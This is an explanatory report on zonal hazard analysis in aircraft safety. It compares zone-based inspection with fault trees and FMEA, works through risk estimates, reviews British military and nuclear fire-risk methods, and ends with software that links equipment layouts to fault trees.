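A hypothetical aircraft with 20 structural zones, 20 zones with one or two components, 15 with several and 5 crowded ones would take between 80 and 150 hours to inspect. This estimate excludes the time needed to look for hazards that cross between zones and to estimate probabilities.

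The team then collects maintenance manuals, drawings and any earlier zonal studies. These studies are useful, but Jones and Wilson warn analysts not to let them dictate the results. During a preliminary visit to the aircraft, the team lists the systems in each zone, the failures that could affect neighbouring systems, and conditions such as temperature and voltage.

The last step before the survey is to write a checklist. Jones and Wilson criticise ZSA but consider the checklist worthwhile because it keeps inspections consistent and preserves lessons from earlier aircraft. They want inspectors to use it as a prompt and to keep looking for things that are not on it.

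### Looking behind the panels

The best aircraft for a ZHA team to inspect is one that has just come from ordinary use, because dirt and residue can show where fluid has been leaking. Airmen normally clean an aircraft before showing it to visitors, but the team would prefer to see it uncleaned.

Mechanics remove the access panels and, where necessary, equipment that blocks the view. The inspectors use a light, a mirror and a camera to see into places they cannot enter. They work through the checklist but also consider how each pipe, wire and component, including small items that do not belong to a major system, could affect the others.

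Some hazards exist only while something is moving. The landing gear, for example, passes close to different parts of its bay as it retracts. Jones and Wilson suggest inspecting the gear at several stages of retraction, or filming the movement if that is safe.

The left and right wings need separate inspections. Jones and Wilson have found that zones that look symmetrical rarely are, and that the same components may not interact in the same way on both sides. For example, a pipe routed a few centimetres differently on one side could pass above a hot surface there but not on the other.

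The inspectors photograph each zone and fill in a worksheet with the aircraft's number, the condition of the zone and anything they could not see. If a component is missing during the inspection, they record that too, and somebody has to reassess the zone after mechanics refit the component. A separate sheet describes each hazard, the accident it could cause and the severity of that accident. The team leader tells the aircraft's project team straight away about anything that could be an immediate danger, without waiting for the final report.

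Military mechanics already carry out routine inspections called zonal surveys, which look similar to a ZHA but are meant to find damage so that someone can repair it. A mechanic who finds torn insulation on a bleed air pipe reports it for repair. A ZHA analyst would also ask what fluids could reach the exposed surface, and whether the same thing could happen on other aircraft. Regular surveys are one of the best protections against many of the hazards that a ZHA finds.

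Besides fluids and hot surfaces, analysts look for defects that seem cosmetic and are hazardous only because of what is next to them. In one cockpit, the trim around the pilots' feet had come loose because its Velcro had worn out. It could have caught on the rudder pedals and prevented the pilot from steering.

### Grease beside the oxygen

In a large transport aircraft, surveyors found grease in the compartments that held the liquid oxygen equipment. The grease came from the support beams of the nose landing gear. Mechanics lubricated these beams regularly, as the maintenance policy required, and the surplus squeezed out of their pivots into the compartments. Grease can ignite without a spark in air that contains too much oxygen. From the details that Jones and Wilson give, the entry for this hazard would look something like this:

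| Part of the entry | Description |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Grease lies in a compartment where oxygen may leak |
| First cause | Grease squeezes out of the landing gear pivots during routine lubrication |
| Second cause | Oxygen leaks from a union, a valve or a damaged pipe |
| Accident sequence | Grease collects, oxygen leaks, the oxygen level in the compartment rises, and the grease catches fire |
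| Existing protection | Caps over the pivots, and a notice telling mechanics to keep the area free of grease and clear the oxygen before opening the pivots |
| Possible action | Check the rest of the fleet for grease, and add its removal to the lubrication instructions |

The grease was there, so the protection had not worked. Jones and Wilson attribute this to the design, a maintenance policy that did too little to prevent the build-up, and mechanics who were not aware enough of the danger.

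The landing gear and the oxygen system have no functional connection, and nothing in the landing gear had to fail. An FMEA of the landing gear might list too little grease, because the pivots could wear or seize, but the analyst would have no particular reason to list a correctly greased pivot. An FMEA of the oxygen system should include leaks, but the analyst would have to know about the grease to see how serious they could be. A fault tree with "fire in the oxygen compartment" at the top might have led an analyst to ask what could burn there, but she would probably still have had to go and look.

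Ordinary maintenance also kept producing the grease, so cleaning the compartment once would remove the hazard only until the next lubrication. The long-term remedy has to change the maintenance instructions or the design.

### Hazards that cross between zones

Cross-zonal hazards are easy to overlook mainly because each inspector may see only part of the hazard. One inspector may find a leak but nothing nearby that could ignite it, while a second finds a hot surface in another zone but no fuel. Both worksheets could be accurate and the team could still miss the fire risk.

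Jones and Wilson report that many zonal assessments of modifications did not consider whether the new equipment could affect anything outside its own zone, and they suspect that this reflects a lack of guidance in ARP 4761. Modifications are a likely source of trouble because the engineer naturally concentrates on where the new equipment goes. When the FAA describes the appraisal of an installation, which includes checking clearances, it singles out modifications made after entry into service.

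A complete review would compare every possible cause in each zone with every system in every other zone. An aircraft with 60 zones has 3,540 combinations of a zone where a cause starts and another where it does harm, and each combination may involve many components. Jones and Wilson advise doing this review after all the individual surveys, when the analyst has a full list of causes and knows which equipment is vulnerable. Because the review is so large and comes near the end of the inspection work, it would be an obvious thing to cut to save time.

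The analyst can reduce the number of combinations to check by asking how a cause could travel between zones. Fuel may run through a drain hole but not through a sealed bulkhead. A fragment from a fast-moving part may pass through several zones, while a drip of oil will not. The distance between the zones also matters. Chen and Fielding start this earlier in the process by marking the external failure modes on their list that could affect other zones. The analyst should record each ruled-out combination as an assumption, because a later modification might make a new hole in the bulkhead.

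ASEMS Online recommends tracing the routes by which a hazard could spread into neighbouring compartments, because the hazard can be stopped along them. If fuel leaks along a wing, for example, one barrier across its route might keep it away from several ignition sources. Shielding each source separately would take more work and might miss one.

Fluid can travel from one zone to another along the outside of the aircraft after leaking through the skin or leaving through a discharge valve. It can also reach equipment mounted on the surface, such as a light. An inspector working from one internal compartment to the next would miss this, so Jones and Wilson treat the outer surface as a separate zone and inspect it like the others.

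Saab's analysts once treated the whole aircraft as a single zone to study its wiring. Two wires that had to be well apart could run in different zones with only a wall between them, and a zone-by-zone inspection might wrongly treat them as far enough apart. Viewing one kind of component across the whole aircraft works well for wiring because a computer model can highlight it, but it would not reveal an interaction between a wire and a pipe unless the analyst displayed both.

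### Estimating the risk

To estimate the risk of a zonal hazard, the analyst writes out its accident sequence and gives each step a probability. The analyst usually starts by dividing the number of relevant faults in maintenance records and safety reports by the fleet's flying hours, then adjusts this rate using condition surveys and interviews with people who fly and maintain the aircraft. For instance, if mechanics say they often wipe up small leaks without reporting them, the recorded rate is too low.

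Jones and Wilson give no formula for the adjustment, so two analysts could reach rather different figures from the same interviews. They argue that several imperfect sources are still safer than one. Without usable records, the analyst has to rely on judgement alone and should have less confidence in the result.

Imaginary figures for the fuel union show how much the choice of rate matters. Suppose the fleet has recorded 30 fuel union leaks in 100,000 flying hours, a rate of 3 × 10^-4 per hour. Suppose also that half of the leaks from a union above the valve would reach it, that the valve is hot enough 40% of the time, and that one in ten such contacts starts a fire. The probability of a fire would then be:

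3 × 10^-4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 6 × 10^-6 per flying hour

This is six times the military target for losing an aircraft from all causes combined. But the aircraft might have 60 fuel unions, only one of which is above the valve. If they all leak equally often, this one leaks at a rate of 5 × 10^-6 per hour, and the probability of a fire falls to 10^-7.

Jones and Wilson recognise that fleet-wide rates overstate the risk when an interaction is possible in only one or a few zones. They advise spending time on a more local figure only if the first estimate of the risk is high. That is reasonable, but dividing the rate by 60 may understate the risk if heat from the valve makes this union leak more often than the others.

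If the assessment includes protective measures, the analyst has to justify how much each one reduces the risk. A fire detection system may not perform as well as its manufacturer claims, so Jones and Wilson encourage analysts to challenge the quoted figures. The analyst then combines the probability with the severity of the accident to find a risk level in the aircraft's risk matrix. This level is provisional until the responsible airworthiness authority has considered it.

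Each finding then has to go into the hazard log, but it may not need a new entry. If the log already contains the hazard and its causes, the safety manager only has to check that the probabilities are still right. In other cases, the log contains the hazard but is missing one of its causes, or the whole accident sequence is new. An interaction that disables a single instrument is usually several steps away from an accident, so it is more likely to appear as a cause of a larger hazard than as a hazard itself.

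The entry describes the aircraft as the surveyors found it. New equipment, heavier loads, a different climate or a change in maintenance could create another hazard in the zone or make an existing one more likely. Someone then has to re-examine that zone and any others the change could affect.

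## What decides which method to use when causes are spread through a system?

Another imaginary aircraft has 300 points that might leak fuel and 40 that might ignite it. If any leak could reach any ignition source, there would be 300 × 40, or 12,000, pairs to examine. If the aircraft instead has 20 sealed zones, each with 15 of the leak points and 2 of the ignition sources, a leak can reach only the two sources in its own zone. Each zone then has 30 pairs, and the whole aircraft has 600.

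Real walls have drain holes and gaps for pipes and wires, so fuel may cross from one zone to another. Each pair of zones it can cross between adds 60 combinations of a leak and an ignition source, counting both directions. Twenty zones make 190 pairs, so if all the walls leak, they add 11,400 combinations and bring the total back to 12,000. If the zones are in a row and fuel can get only as far as the next one, it can cross between just 19 pairs, and the total is 1,740. Dividing the aircraft into zones therefore saves work only if the analyst can rule out most of the routes between them.

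The saving also depends on where the equipment is. If two crowded zones together contained half of the leak points and half of the ignition sources, the aircraft would have about 1,670 pairs instead of 600, even with sealed walls. But 1,500 of them would be in those two zones, so inspectors would know where to spend their time.

These numbers make fault trees look worse than they are. An analyst needs to enter only 340 basic events, one for each leak point and ignition source, and a computer can multiply out the 12,000 pairs. Her tree will include pairs that sealed walls keep apart, such as a leak in the tail and a hot surface in the nose, but the computer can discard these 11,400 pairs if she labels each event with its zone. Knowing where things are shortens the list, whether the analyst uses a fault tree or zonal analysis.

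### The argument for starting with places

A supporter of zonal analysis could argue that when causes are numerous and minor, engineers should put most of their effort into places. The argument has three premises:

- Nobody can list all the causes.
- The causes do harm only where certain things meet, such as fuel and a hot surface.
- A barrier at the meeting place works whatever the cause.

If all three are true, engineers can prevent an accident without knowing what would have started it. A shield over the hot valve would keep fuel off it whether the leak came from a cracked fuel union, a loose one, or a defect nobody had thought of. In the imaginary aircraft, 40 shields would protect against all 12,000 pairs, while preventing the leaks would mean making 300 joints leakproof. Engineers use the same idea in airliners that fill the space above their fuel with nitrogen-rich air, which keeps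 the vapour from burning no matter what makes the spark.

There is good evidence that analysts cannot list every cause. For example, both hospital teams overlooked missed doses. But inspectors need to know what each component might do to its neighbours, so they also work from an incomplete list.

Their list can at least be much shorter, because they can often ignore why a part failed. A union might leak because of a worn seal, a crack, vibration or a careless mechanic. An FMEA may need to distinguish these causes, but someone assessing the danger to the valve underneath only needs to know that the union can leak. Most mechanical parts can harm their neighbours in only a few ways, such as leaking, overheating, sparking, breaking up or rubbing against something. The premise is easier to defend if it is stated as a claim that the causes are too numerous to list but their physical effects are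 not.

Even that is doubtful for electronics. Jones and Wilson write that predicting the failures of integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share computers, is "not likely to be feasible". An inspector can predict that a computer might overheat and damage whatever is beside it, but not which wrong commands it might send.

### Harm without a meeting place

Wrong commands are also a problem for the premise that harm happens only where things meet. When Saab's analysts study a whole aircraft, they check that no single failure could disable both steering and braking on landing, or both the radio and the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic control. The equipment for two such functions might be far apart and still depend on the same power supply or software. An inspector could examine both places without noticing this shared dependence, and a shield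 would not stop both functions from failing together.

Harm can also spread through people's actions. The faulty frequency meter gave the crew a false reading, which led them to switch off all their generators, but it did not damage anything near it.

One reply is that signals and power travel through physical things, which have locations. Johansson and colleagues report that a zonal analysis at Saab revealed that designers had routed signals through too few main wiring ducts, which compromised the backups for several functions. The designers then added more ducts. This reply works where the danger is damage to the wires, but an undamaged wire can still carry a wrong command. To find that hazard, an analyst has to trace what each signal does.

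### Barriers that fail

The premise about barriers needs the most qualification. Two of the barriers in Jones and Wilson's examples, the torn insulation and the caps meant to keep grease away from the oxygen, had already failed. When a barrier fails, the aircraft loses its protection against every cause at once. The failure may go unnoticed because nothing happens until there is a leak.

Suppose the insulation at one spot tears once in 10,000 flying hours on average, and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. A tear will last about 500 hours before someone finds it, so the hot surface will be bare roughly 5% of the time. If the operator doubles the inspection interval, that figure will nearly double. Jones and Wilson warn against setting the interval mainly to keep as many aircraft as possible available to fly.

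Still, insulation that is intact 95% of the time makes a fire at that spot about 20 times less likely, including a fire from a leak that nobody predicted. The ways one piece of insulation can fail are also much easier to list than the ways fuel might escape. An engineer can therefore use a zonal survey to decide where to put a barrier and a small fault tree to study how the barrier might fail.

The tree should include anything that could both cause the leak and disable the barrier. A fragment from a broken fan, for example, might cut a fuel pipe and tear the insulation beside it. The premise should be that a barrier works against every cause that does not also disable the barrier.

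A barrier may also prevent only one of the possible accidents. The chafing hydraulic pipes on the helicopter could have led to a fire or a loss of tail rotor control. Shielding the nearby wires might have prevented the fire, but it would not have restored the hydraulic pressure the pilot needed.

### Knowing what to repair

Another objection to relying on zones is that a mechanic has to repair a particular part. In one survey, Jones and Wilson found flammable fluid leaking from a union and collecting in the zone. The staff responsible for the aircraft ordered regular cleaning while they considered a permanent solution. The cleaning made a fire less likely but did not stop the leak.

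On another aircraft, the surveyors found flying control cables rubbing against the structure. This time the staff ordered mechanics to restore the clearance, which removed the cause. If the surveyors had recorded only that the zone contained a control hazard, the staff would not have ordered that repair.

The remedy is to record the causes separately even when they belong to one hazard. Jones and Wilson do this for hydraulic fires, listing leaking fluid as one cause and sparking wires as another. Mechanics then know what kind of fault to look for, but they may still have to find out which of 15 joints is leaking and whether the seal, the pipe or poor installation is the cause.

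### What a list of causes does better

Causal enumeration is better for deciding which repair would help most. If one type of seal causes most of the leaks in an aircraft, replacing it throughout the fleet will reduce the risk in every zone, including zones with no shields. Inspectors might record the same leaks as separate problems in a dozen compartments. They can find such patterns by comparing their worksheets, as Jones and Wilson did with poorly maintained wiring in certain zones of an aircraft, but sorting the failures by part makes the pattern more obvious.

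Lists of causes also let engineers compare designs. If each of the water tank's five possible causes of rupture has a probability of 0.001, the total probability of rupture is about 0.001003, almost all of it from a defective tank. A second, independent relief valve would make excess pressure a thousand times less likely, but it would reduce the chance of a rupture by only 0.3%. Halving the rate of tank defects would reduce that chance by almost half. An inspector might well notice that the tank had only one relief valve and recommend another, which would be a poor use of the money.

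Numerical targets are another reason to use a fault tree. Even if an inspector is right that a fire is very unlikely, somebody still has to combine the probabilities of all its causes and compare the total with the civil ceiling. A zonal survey helps check whether the supposedly separate causes could affect one another.

### Choosing for a particular hazard

The analyst should usually decide where to start by considering how the harm spreads. If it spreads through fluid, heat, fragments or contact, she can rule out many combinations by looking at the layout. If it spreads through commands, readings or shared software, she needs to trace the system's functions. An aircraft has hazards of both kinds, so it makes more sense to choose a starting point for each hazard than for the whole aircraft.

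She should then ask whether anyone can predict how the equipment will fail. A fault tree is a good choice for a few valves with well-understood failures. For thousands of pipe joints, it may be enough to know that any of them could leak. When nobody can predict the wrong commands a computer might send, neither method will produce a complete answer. Engineers then have to limit what those commands can do, for example by giving the pilot a separate way to override them.

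Good failure records are a reason to choose causal enumeration, but records alone rarely prove that a failure is very unlikely. If a fleet has flown 100,000 hours without a leak from the union above the hot valve, the operator can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 3 × 10^-5 per hour. If one leak in 50 would start a fire, the risk of fire could be as high as 6 × 10^-7 per hour, more than half the military target for losing the aircraft from all causes. An engineer can recommend a shield without knowing the exact rate.

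Zonal findings can also show which records are worth improving. Jones and Wilson suggest ordering mechanics to report every fault in the components that create significant zonal risks, which is more practical than demanding perfect records for the whole aircraft.

The stage of a project also limits the choice. There are no zones to inspect until designers have decided where to put the equipment. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP04* (2007), a procedure for the earliest stage of British defence projects, listed five suitable techniques, including an FMEA of functions but not zonal analysis. The ministry has since archived the procedure as out of date, but the reason for the omission still applies.

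ASEMS Online advises starting a zonal analysis as soon as designers begin to consider the layout. It gives the example of a fuel tank. Engineers may understand the tank's dangers well, but it would be much more dangerous directly beneath a flight deck, and an analyst who studied only the tank would miss that added danger.

Cost can also limit the response to an analysis. Some of Saab's common mode findings conflicted with decisions by its economy department and were difficult to correct. Saab's analysts sometimes recommended a redesign or new purchasing procedures when backup components came from the same manufacturer.

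A zonal survey of an in-service aircraft requires taking it out of use and removing its panels. Causal enumeration avoids this but may require design records that nobody can find. If a pipe is pressing against a large bundle of wires, it may be cheaper to move the pipe than to work out what every wire does.

Finally, the analyst should consider what she is trying to prove. Jones and Wilson advise caution about relying on an FMEA alone to support a claim about zonal hazards, because an FMEA starts from functional failures. Military engineers often already have one from maintenance planning and may be tempted to reuse it in the safety case. A zonal survey cannot support a claim about total risk, because finding and fixing hazards in every compartment does not show that the remaining risks add up to an acceptable total.

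### Four kinds of aircraft

Jones and Wilson describe four typical situations in British military aviation and recommend a strategy for each:

| Aircraft | Evidence usually available | Recommended zonal work |
|---|---|---|
| New, or in service for only a few years | A manufacturer's zonal safety analysis (ZSA), based on theory or limited experience | Assess the unresolved findings and independently examine a sample of zones |
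| Mid-life, with some modifications | A ZSA from entry into service and a reasonably mature hazard log | Assess what has changed |
| Mature, with numerous modifications | In-service failure data, but few original design records | Survey the whole aircraft |
| Undergoing a major upgrade | A defined list of changes to systems in several zones | Assess those changes and their effects elsewhere |

The aircraft's age matters mainly because it affects how far the owner can trust the existing evidence. For a mid-life aircraft, reviewing only the changes is reasonable if the original ZSA was thorough and the hazard log records its findings correctly. Otherwise the baseline is unreliable, and Jones and Wilson recommend a complete zonal hazard analysis (ZHA).

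If the sample of zones on a new aircraft exposes gaps in the ZSA, a desk study may not be cheaper than a complete ZHA. Jones and Wilson argue that gathering enough documents and reconciling their different assumptions would soon use up any savings. This is plausible for an aircraft whose manufacturer, operator and maintenance staff have kept separate records.

The fourth situation is easier to plan for than ordinary mid-life change because the team knows what the upgrade includes. An upgrade can reduce zonal risk by removing components or replacing them with more reliable ones, but even a small upgrade can add many interactions. In the imaginary aircraft whose zones are in a row, one new ignition source in a middle zone would create 15 new pairs with leaks in that zone and another 30 with leaks in the zones on either side. A team that inspected only the zone with the new equipment would miss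 two-thirds of these pairs.

In all four situations, the question is how much zonal work to do. Jones and Wilson do not suggest giving up fault trees in any of them, and they say ZHA alone will not find every credible risk.

### What the standards require

Civil and British military authorities do not present the two methods as alternatives either. In civil certification, a fault tree alone would leave its assumption of independence largely untested, while a ZSA checklist would not provide the probability that the FAA expects for a catastrophic failure condition.

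The general British defence standard, Def Stan 00-056, applies to products, services and systems that contractors supply. Its current edition is the MOD's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). Jones and Wilson cite an earlier edition to support using a diverse range of techniques.

The MOD's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021) also distinguishes hazard identification, which means finding and listing the hazards and accidents, from hazard analysis, which means examining them in detail. A zonal survey is particularly useful for identification and a fault tree for analysis, although an FMEA can contribute to both.

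The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) sets separate rules for military aircraft. The ninth issue of its *RA 1210*, which covers risk to life, lists several ways to identify hazards, including previous incidents, checklists, zonal analysis and STAMP, an approach that treats accidents as failures of control. The list is open-ended and does not name fault trees or FMEA. The MAA says duty holders could combine techniques to gain high confidence that they have found all credible hazards.

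The MAA published the tenth issue of *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210* (2026) on 4 June. Its *Notice of Authorized Amendment* describes only a change of terminology, from "Defence Aviation" to "Defence Air Environment", so the approach to hazards appears unchanged.

The MAA allows duty holders to argue in several ways that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They can cite compliance with a recognised standard, but the MAA regards good practice as only the minimum. They can also compare the costs and benefits of a safety measure, but this cannot be the sole basis for the decision. A duty holder therefore cannot rely entirely on a completed ZSA checklist or a favourable cost-benefit calculation.

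The MAA has duty holders classify single risks using four likelihood bands, from events likely to happen several times a year to those unlikely to happen in ten years, without demanding precise probabilities. The two earlier estimates for a fire at the fuel union were 6 × 10^-6 and 10^-7 per flying hour. In a fleet that flies 20,000 hours a year, these would mean 1.2 or 0.02 fires in ten years. If a fire would kill at least three of the crew, the MAA would class the risk as high on the first estimate and medium on the second, but the same level of duty holder would own it in either case.

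A zonal team can therefore often classify a hazard without knowing its exact probability. The classification does not show whether the risk is ALARP, so the duty holder still has to consider fitting the shield. Showing that the whole aircraft meets its target of 10^-6 per flying hour requires a numerical estimate for each contribution, because four broad bands are too imprecise to add up.

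## How can zone findings be put into a calculated risk?

To calculate the risk from fire, nuclear engineers divide a plant into compartments, work out what a fire in each one would destroy, and rerun the plant's fault trees with that equipment set to "failed". This gives an annual frequency of core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel) for each compartment. They can then add up these frequencies and compare the total with the risk from other kinds of accident.

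The method comes from *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities*, published in 2005 by the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include electricity companies. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment. In the 1990s, almost every US nuclear operator used EPRI's earlier methods to look for weaknesses to fire. The NRC accepted them for that purpose but had technical objections to wider use. In 2004, the NRC began to let operators replace its older, fixed fire requirements with a standard based partly on calculated risk. EPRI and the NRC issued the new method to support operators who made the change.

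### From a room to a frequency

After dividing up the plant, the analyst lists the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely after a fire. She then traces the cables that serve this equipment, because a pump far from the fire can still stop if its power cable burns. A damaged cable can also send a false command, for example by opening a valve that should stay shut. EPRI and NRC call this a spurious actuation. They want the list to include equipment that could defeat a safety system by operating at the wrong time, even if the shutdown doesn't require it.

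The analyst can drop a compartment immediately if it contains none of the listed equipment or cables and a fire there could not cause the reactor to shut down. For the others, she estimates the risk of each fire scenario, which is a particular fire with a particular set of damage. The calculation has four terms:

Frequency of core damage = ignition frequency × severity factor × probability of non-suppression × conditional probability of core damage

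| Term | Meaning | Imaginary value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition frequency | How often a fire starts there | 10^-3 per year |
| Severity factor | Fraction of those fires that could grow large enough to do the damage | 0.1 |
| Probability of non-suppression | Chance that neither people nor sprinklers put the fire out in time | 0.2 |
| Conditional probability of core damage | Chance that the plant cannot protect the core after losing that equipment | 10^-2 |

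With these values, the frequency of core damage from the scenario is:

10^-3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 10^-2 = 2 × 10^-7 per year

The last term comes from the fault trees. Suppose a plant has two pumps, A and B, and either can keep the core cool. Each fails 1% of the time when the plant needs it. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 10^-4. If a fire destroys pump A's cable, the analyst sets A's failure probability to 1 and the tree gives 10^-2, the value in the table.

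Suppose that pump B's cable runs through the same room, beside A's. The same fire now disables both pumps, so the conditional probability becomes 1 and the frequency of core damage rises a hundredfold, to 2 × 10^-5 per year. A fault tree for the pumps would not normally show that their cables share a room. Someone inspecting the room would see the cables but might not know that they serve pumps that back each other up.

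The calculation also shows which change would help most. Moving B's cable to another room would cut the risk from this scenario by 99%, while halving the number of fires would cut it by only 50%.

Analysts may have hundreds of scenarios, so they use simple rules to exclude minor ignition sources and keep detailed fire modelling for the compartments that seem to matter. EPRI and NRC ask them to consider the combined risk from everything they exclude. The detailed modelling includes fires that spread between compartments, the nuclear equivalent of a cross-zonal hazard. For fires that follow an earthquake, the method has only a qualitative check.

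### How good are the four numbers?

Ignition frequency has some of the best evidence because engineers can count past fires at many plants. EPRI and NRC base it on the equipment in a compartment, such as pumps and electrical cabinets, and rely less than before on the type of room. The frequency is still an average, and a badly maintained cabinet may be much more likely to catch fire than others of its type.

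EPRI and NRC also think analysts can put a numerical range on the uncertainty in the probability of non-suppression. However, any assessment depends on the condition of the plant's fire protection, which their method does not cover evaluating. For example, if a sprinkler system's valve is closed, an analyst who uses a typical figure for the system will get the wrong answer.

The severity factor depends more on judgement. Analysts estimate how a fire would grow with computer models or, where the models cannot handle the problem, with rules based on experiments and experience. EPRI and NRC leave the choice of model to the analyst, who must show that it is valid. When they published the method, a separate project to test five commonly used fire models was still under way.

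The conditional probability of core damage depends on some estimates that are more reliable than others. Engineers have reasonable records of how often pumps and valves fail on their own, but the chance that a burning cable will send a particular false command is much harder to estimate. Tests on cables had improved these estimates, though EPRI and NRC still listed them among the method's limitations. Operator error is also hard to estimate, since operators may have to act quickly while the fire is disabling their instruments. The method provides rough figures for human error that analysts can use for screening, but no detailed procedure for estimating it.

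These uncertainties multiply. If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, and all four were wrong in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel, and a factor of about nine is more realistic. The true frequency in the first example could then be between about 2 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6 per year.

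A comparison of two layouts can be more reliable than the frequencies calculated for each. The first three numbers are the same whether or not pump B's cable lies beside pump A's, so errors in them do not affect the comparison. An engineer can be fairly confident that moving the cable is worthwhile without knowing how often the room will catch fire.

### What the method costs and how well it has worked

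EPRI and NRC estimate that a complete assessment takes at least 4,000 hours of engineering work, and up to about 7,000 in an average case. The most uncertain part is choosing, tracing and analysing the cables and circuits, which takes 600 to 6,000 hours. A plant with good electronic cable records will be near the lower figure, and one with paper records and an old safety analysis will be near the upper one.

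Two plants took part in the first trials. EPRI and the NRC had planned to follow selected fires through the whole process while each plant completed its assessment, but neither plant finished. The teams tested each new procedure at least in part, sometimes with incomplete and possibly inaccurate information. They learned much about the separate steps but could not tell how the new method would change a plant's total estimated risk. Trials at two more plants were planned, and the NRC has since published a supplement with enhancements to the methods.

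The trials are therefore good evidence that engineers can carry out the steps, but not that the totals are right. Operating experience can't show whether the totals are right either. If fires caused core damage at a rate of 10^-5 per year at each of 100 plants, the industry would wait about 1,000 years on average for one case.

### Assuming that everything in the room is lost

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty if the plant can survive losing everything in a compartment. They then have less need to know how often a fire starts there or how quickly someone puts it out.

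The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Assessment of Internal Hazards for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) relies heavily on this kind of argument. The regulator was reviewing a pressurised water reactor that Chinese and French companies proposed to build in Britain. The design separates its main safety divisions with barriers that have to contain fires, floods, explosions, dropped loads and burst pipes. The regulator found enough evidence for most of the barriers. The separation was incomplete in some places, but the companies showed that the plant could largely tolerate losing the systems there. For the exceptions, they argued that the effect on nuclear safety would not be significant.

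The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted the case for this stage of the design but left 23 matters for the future operator to resolve. These included identifying all the necessary safety measures and showing that they would work.

This approach replaces uncertain probabilities with claims about walls, which are easier to check. But it works best when designers plan the separation from the beginning. Aircraft have much less room for separation, and mature aircraft already have their pipes and wires in place.

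### Adding zonal hazards to an aircraft's loss model

British military engineers use a loss model to calculate the chance of losing an aircraft. The model is usually a fault tree with the loss of the aircraft as its top event. Jones and Wilson warn that the calculated chance may be too low if the model leaves out zonal hazards. They recommend comparing the findings of a zonal hazard analysis (ZHA) with the loss model and adding any missing hazards or causes to it.

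The total must then meet the military targets of about 10^-6 per flying hour, or 10^-7 for passenger aircraft. Jones and Wilson wrote in 2016 that these targets apply separately to losing the aircraft and to a technical fault killing anyone on board.

Suppose a loss model for a combat aircraft gives 7 × 10^-7 losses per flying hour but leaves out the fuel union above the hot valve. The rate of fires there was estimated earlier as 6 × 10^-6 per hour, using the leak rate for all 60 unions, and as 10^-7 per hour, using one union's equal share of that rate. If any such fire would destroy the aircraft, the total is 6.7 × 10^-6 with the higher estimate, which is far above the target, and 8 × 10^-7 with the lower one, which meets it.

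The error gets worse as the analyst adds more zones. The imaginary fleet recorded 30 leaks from its fuel unions in 100,000 flying hours. If five unions were above hot surfaces and the analyst used the fleet-wide rate for each, the model would predict 150 leaks from those five alone over the same hours. The analyst can check for this error by adding up the rates for all the individual unions. The total should equal the fleet-wide rate, after any allowance for unreported leaks.

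The shares don't have to be equal. Jones and Wilson note that engineers can usually sort the results of condition surveys by zone, which shows where damage is most common. If the surveys suggested that the union above the valve was three times as likely to leak as each of the other 59, it would get 3 of 62 shares. Its leak rate would be about 1.5 × 10^-5 per hour, and the risk of fire would be about 3 × 10^-7. The loss model's total would then be right at the target, so it would be worth checking whether the surveys predict leaks well.

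The analyst also has to check that the loss model and the ZHA are compatible. Jones and Wilson report that different organisations have often produced them at different times, with different assumptions. For example, the loss model might already contain a rate for engine bay fires from the fleet's accident history. Adding the fire risk from a newly found leak there could count some of the same fires twice.

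In the military approach, the loss model can include only hazards that somebody has found and described. The nuclear approach partly avoids this weakness because analysts work out what a fire would destroy in every compartment, including those where inspectors have seen nothing wrong. However, this analysis covers only fire and requires cable records that few old aircraft have.

### Grouping hazards without losing the zones

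A single entry for all hydraulic fires keeps the hazard log manageable, as Jones and Wilson advise. But the calculated risk can be very misleading if the analyst also treats the whole aircraft as one zone.

A sparking wire can ignite leaking hydraulic fluid only if both are in the same zone. Suppose hydraulic fluid leaks somewhere on an aircraft at a rate of 10^-3 per flying hour, and there is a 1% chance that a damaged wire is sparking somewhere at the time. If the aircraft has 20 sealed zones with equal shares of both, each zone has a leak rate of 5 × 10^-5 per hour and a sparking probability of 5 × 10^-4. The product is 2.5 × 10^-8 per hour for each zone, or 5 × 10^-7 for the whole aircraft. Multiplying the whole-aircraft figures directly gives 10^-5 per hour, which is 20 times too high.

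Leaks and damaged wires may be spread unevenly, though. If two of the zones each had a quarter of the leaks and a quarter of the sparks, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^-6, nearly three times the figure for equal shares. Those two zones would account for about 90% of that total.

The safety manager can therefore keep one entry in the log, but the calculation behind it should have a line for each zone. Otherwise nobody will see that most of the risk comes from two places, where better wiring or a few shields would remove most of it.

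### Software that connects layouts to fault trees

Doing this by hand for a whole aircraft would be slow, and the work would go out of date whenever the design changed. Researchers have developed several ways to connect the layout with the fault trees, but no published trial covers the whole process.

Chen and Fielding did a zonal analysis of the N3-X, NASA's hydrogen-cooled concept aircraft, before its designers had chosen all the components. The FMEA was incomplete, so they used fault trees and an analysis of lost functions to work out how each system might harm its neighbours. They could not check the wiring because nobody had decided where it would go. Their trial showed that analysts can start a zonal analysis from fault trees before there is a full parts list, at least for large items such as tanks and pipelines.

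Chen and Fielding placed their findings on a risk matrix but did not calculate the risks. They found that fragments from a burst engine could hit the hydrogen pipes that lead to the fan motors. They rated the consequences as catastrophic but the event as improbable, so the matrix made the risk "low", the same level as a hazard with no significant effects. They still recommended reinforcing the fuselage because certification rules require protection from burst engines. They suggested that future work should estimate the risks numerically.

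*Design and Research on Safety Analysis Tool for Avionics System* (Liu) describes software that works in the other direction, from fault trees to the layout. Engineers give each piece of electronic equipment a position and a volume in a computer model of the system. The software builds a fault tree by tracing data flow back from the output. It then checks whether any items overlap and whether items that back each other up are in the same hazardous area or too close together.

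In one example, the software found 21 minimal cut sets for the loss of a function, including one failure that could cause the loss by itself. It also found six cases of overlapping equipment. When Liu marked out a hazardous area as a test, the software listed 38 results in which items under the same AND gate were inside that area. Liu concludes that the tool is faster and more effective than building trees by hand, but gives no times for either method and no count of hazards that engineers had missed.

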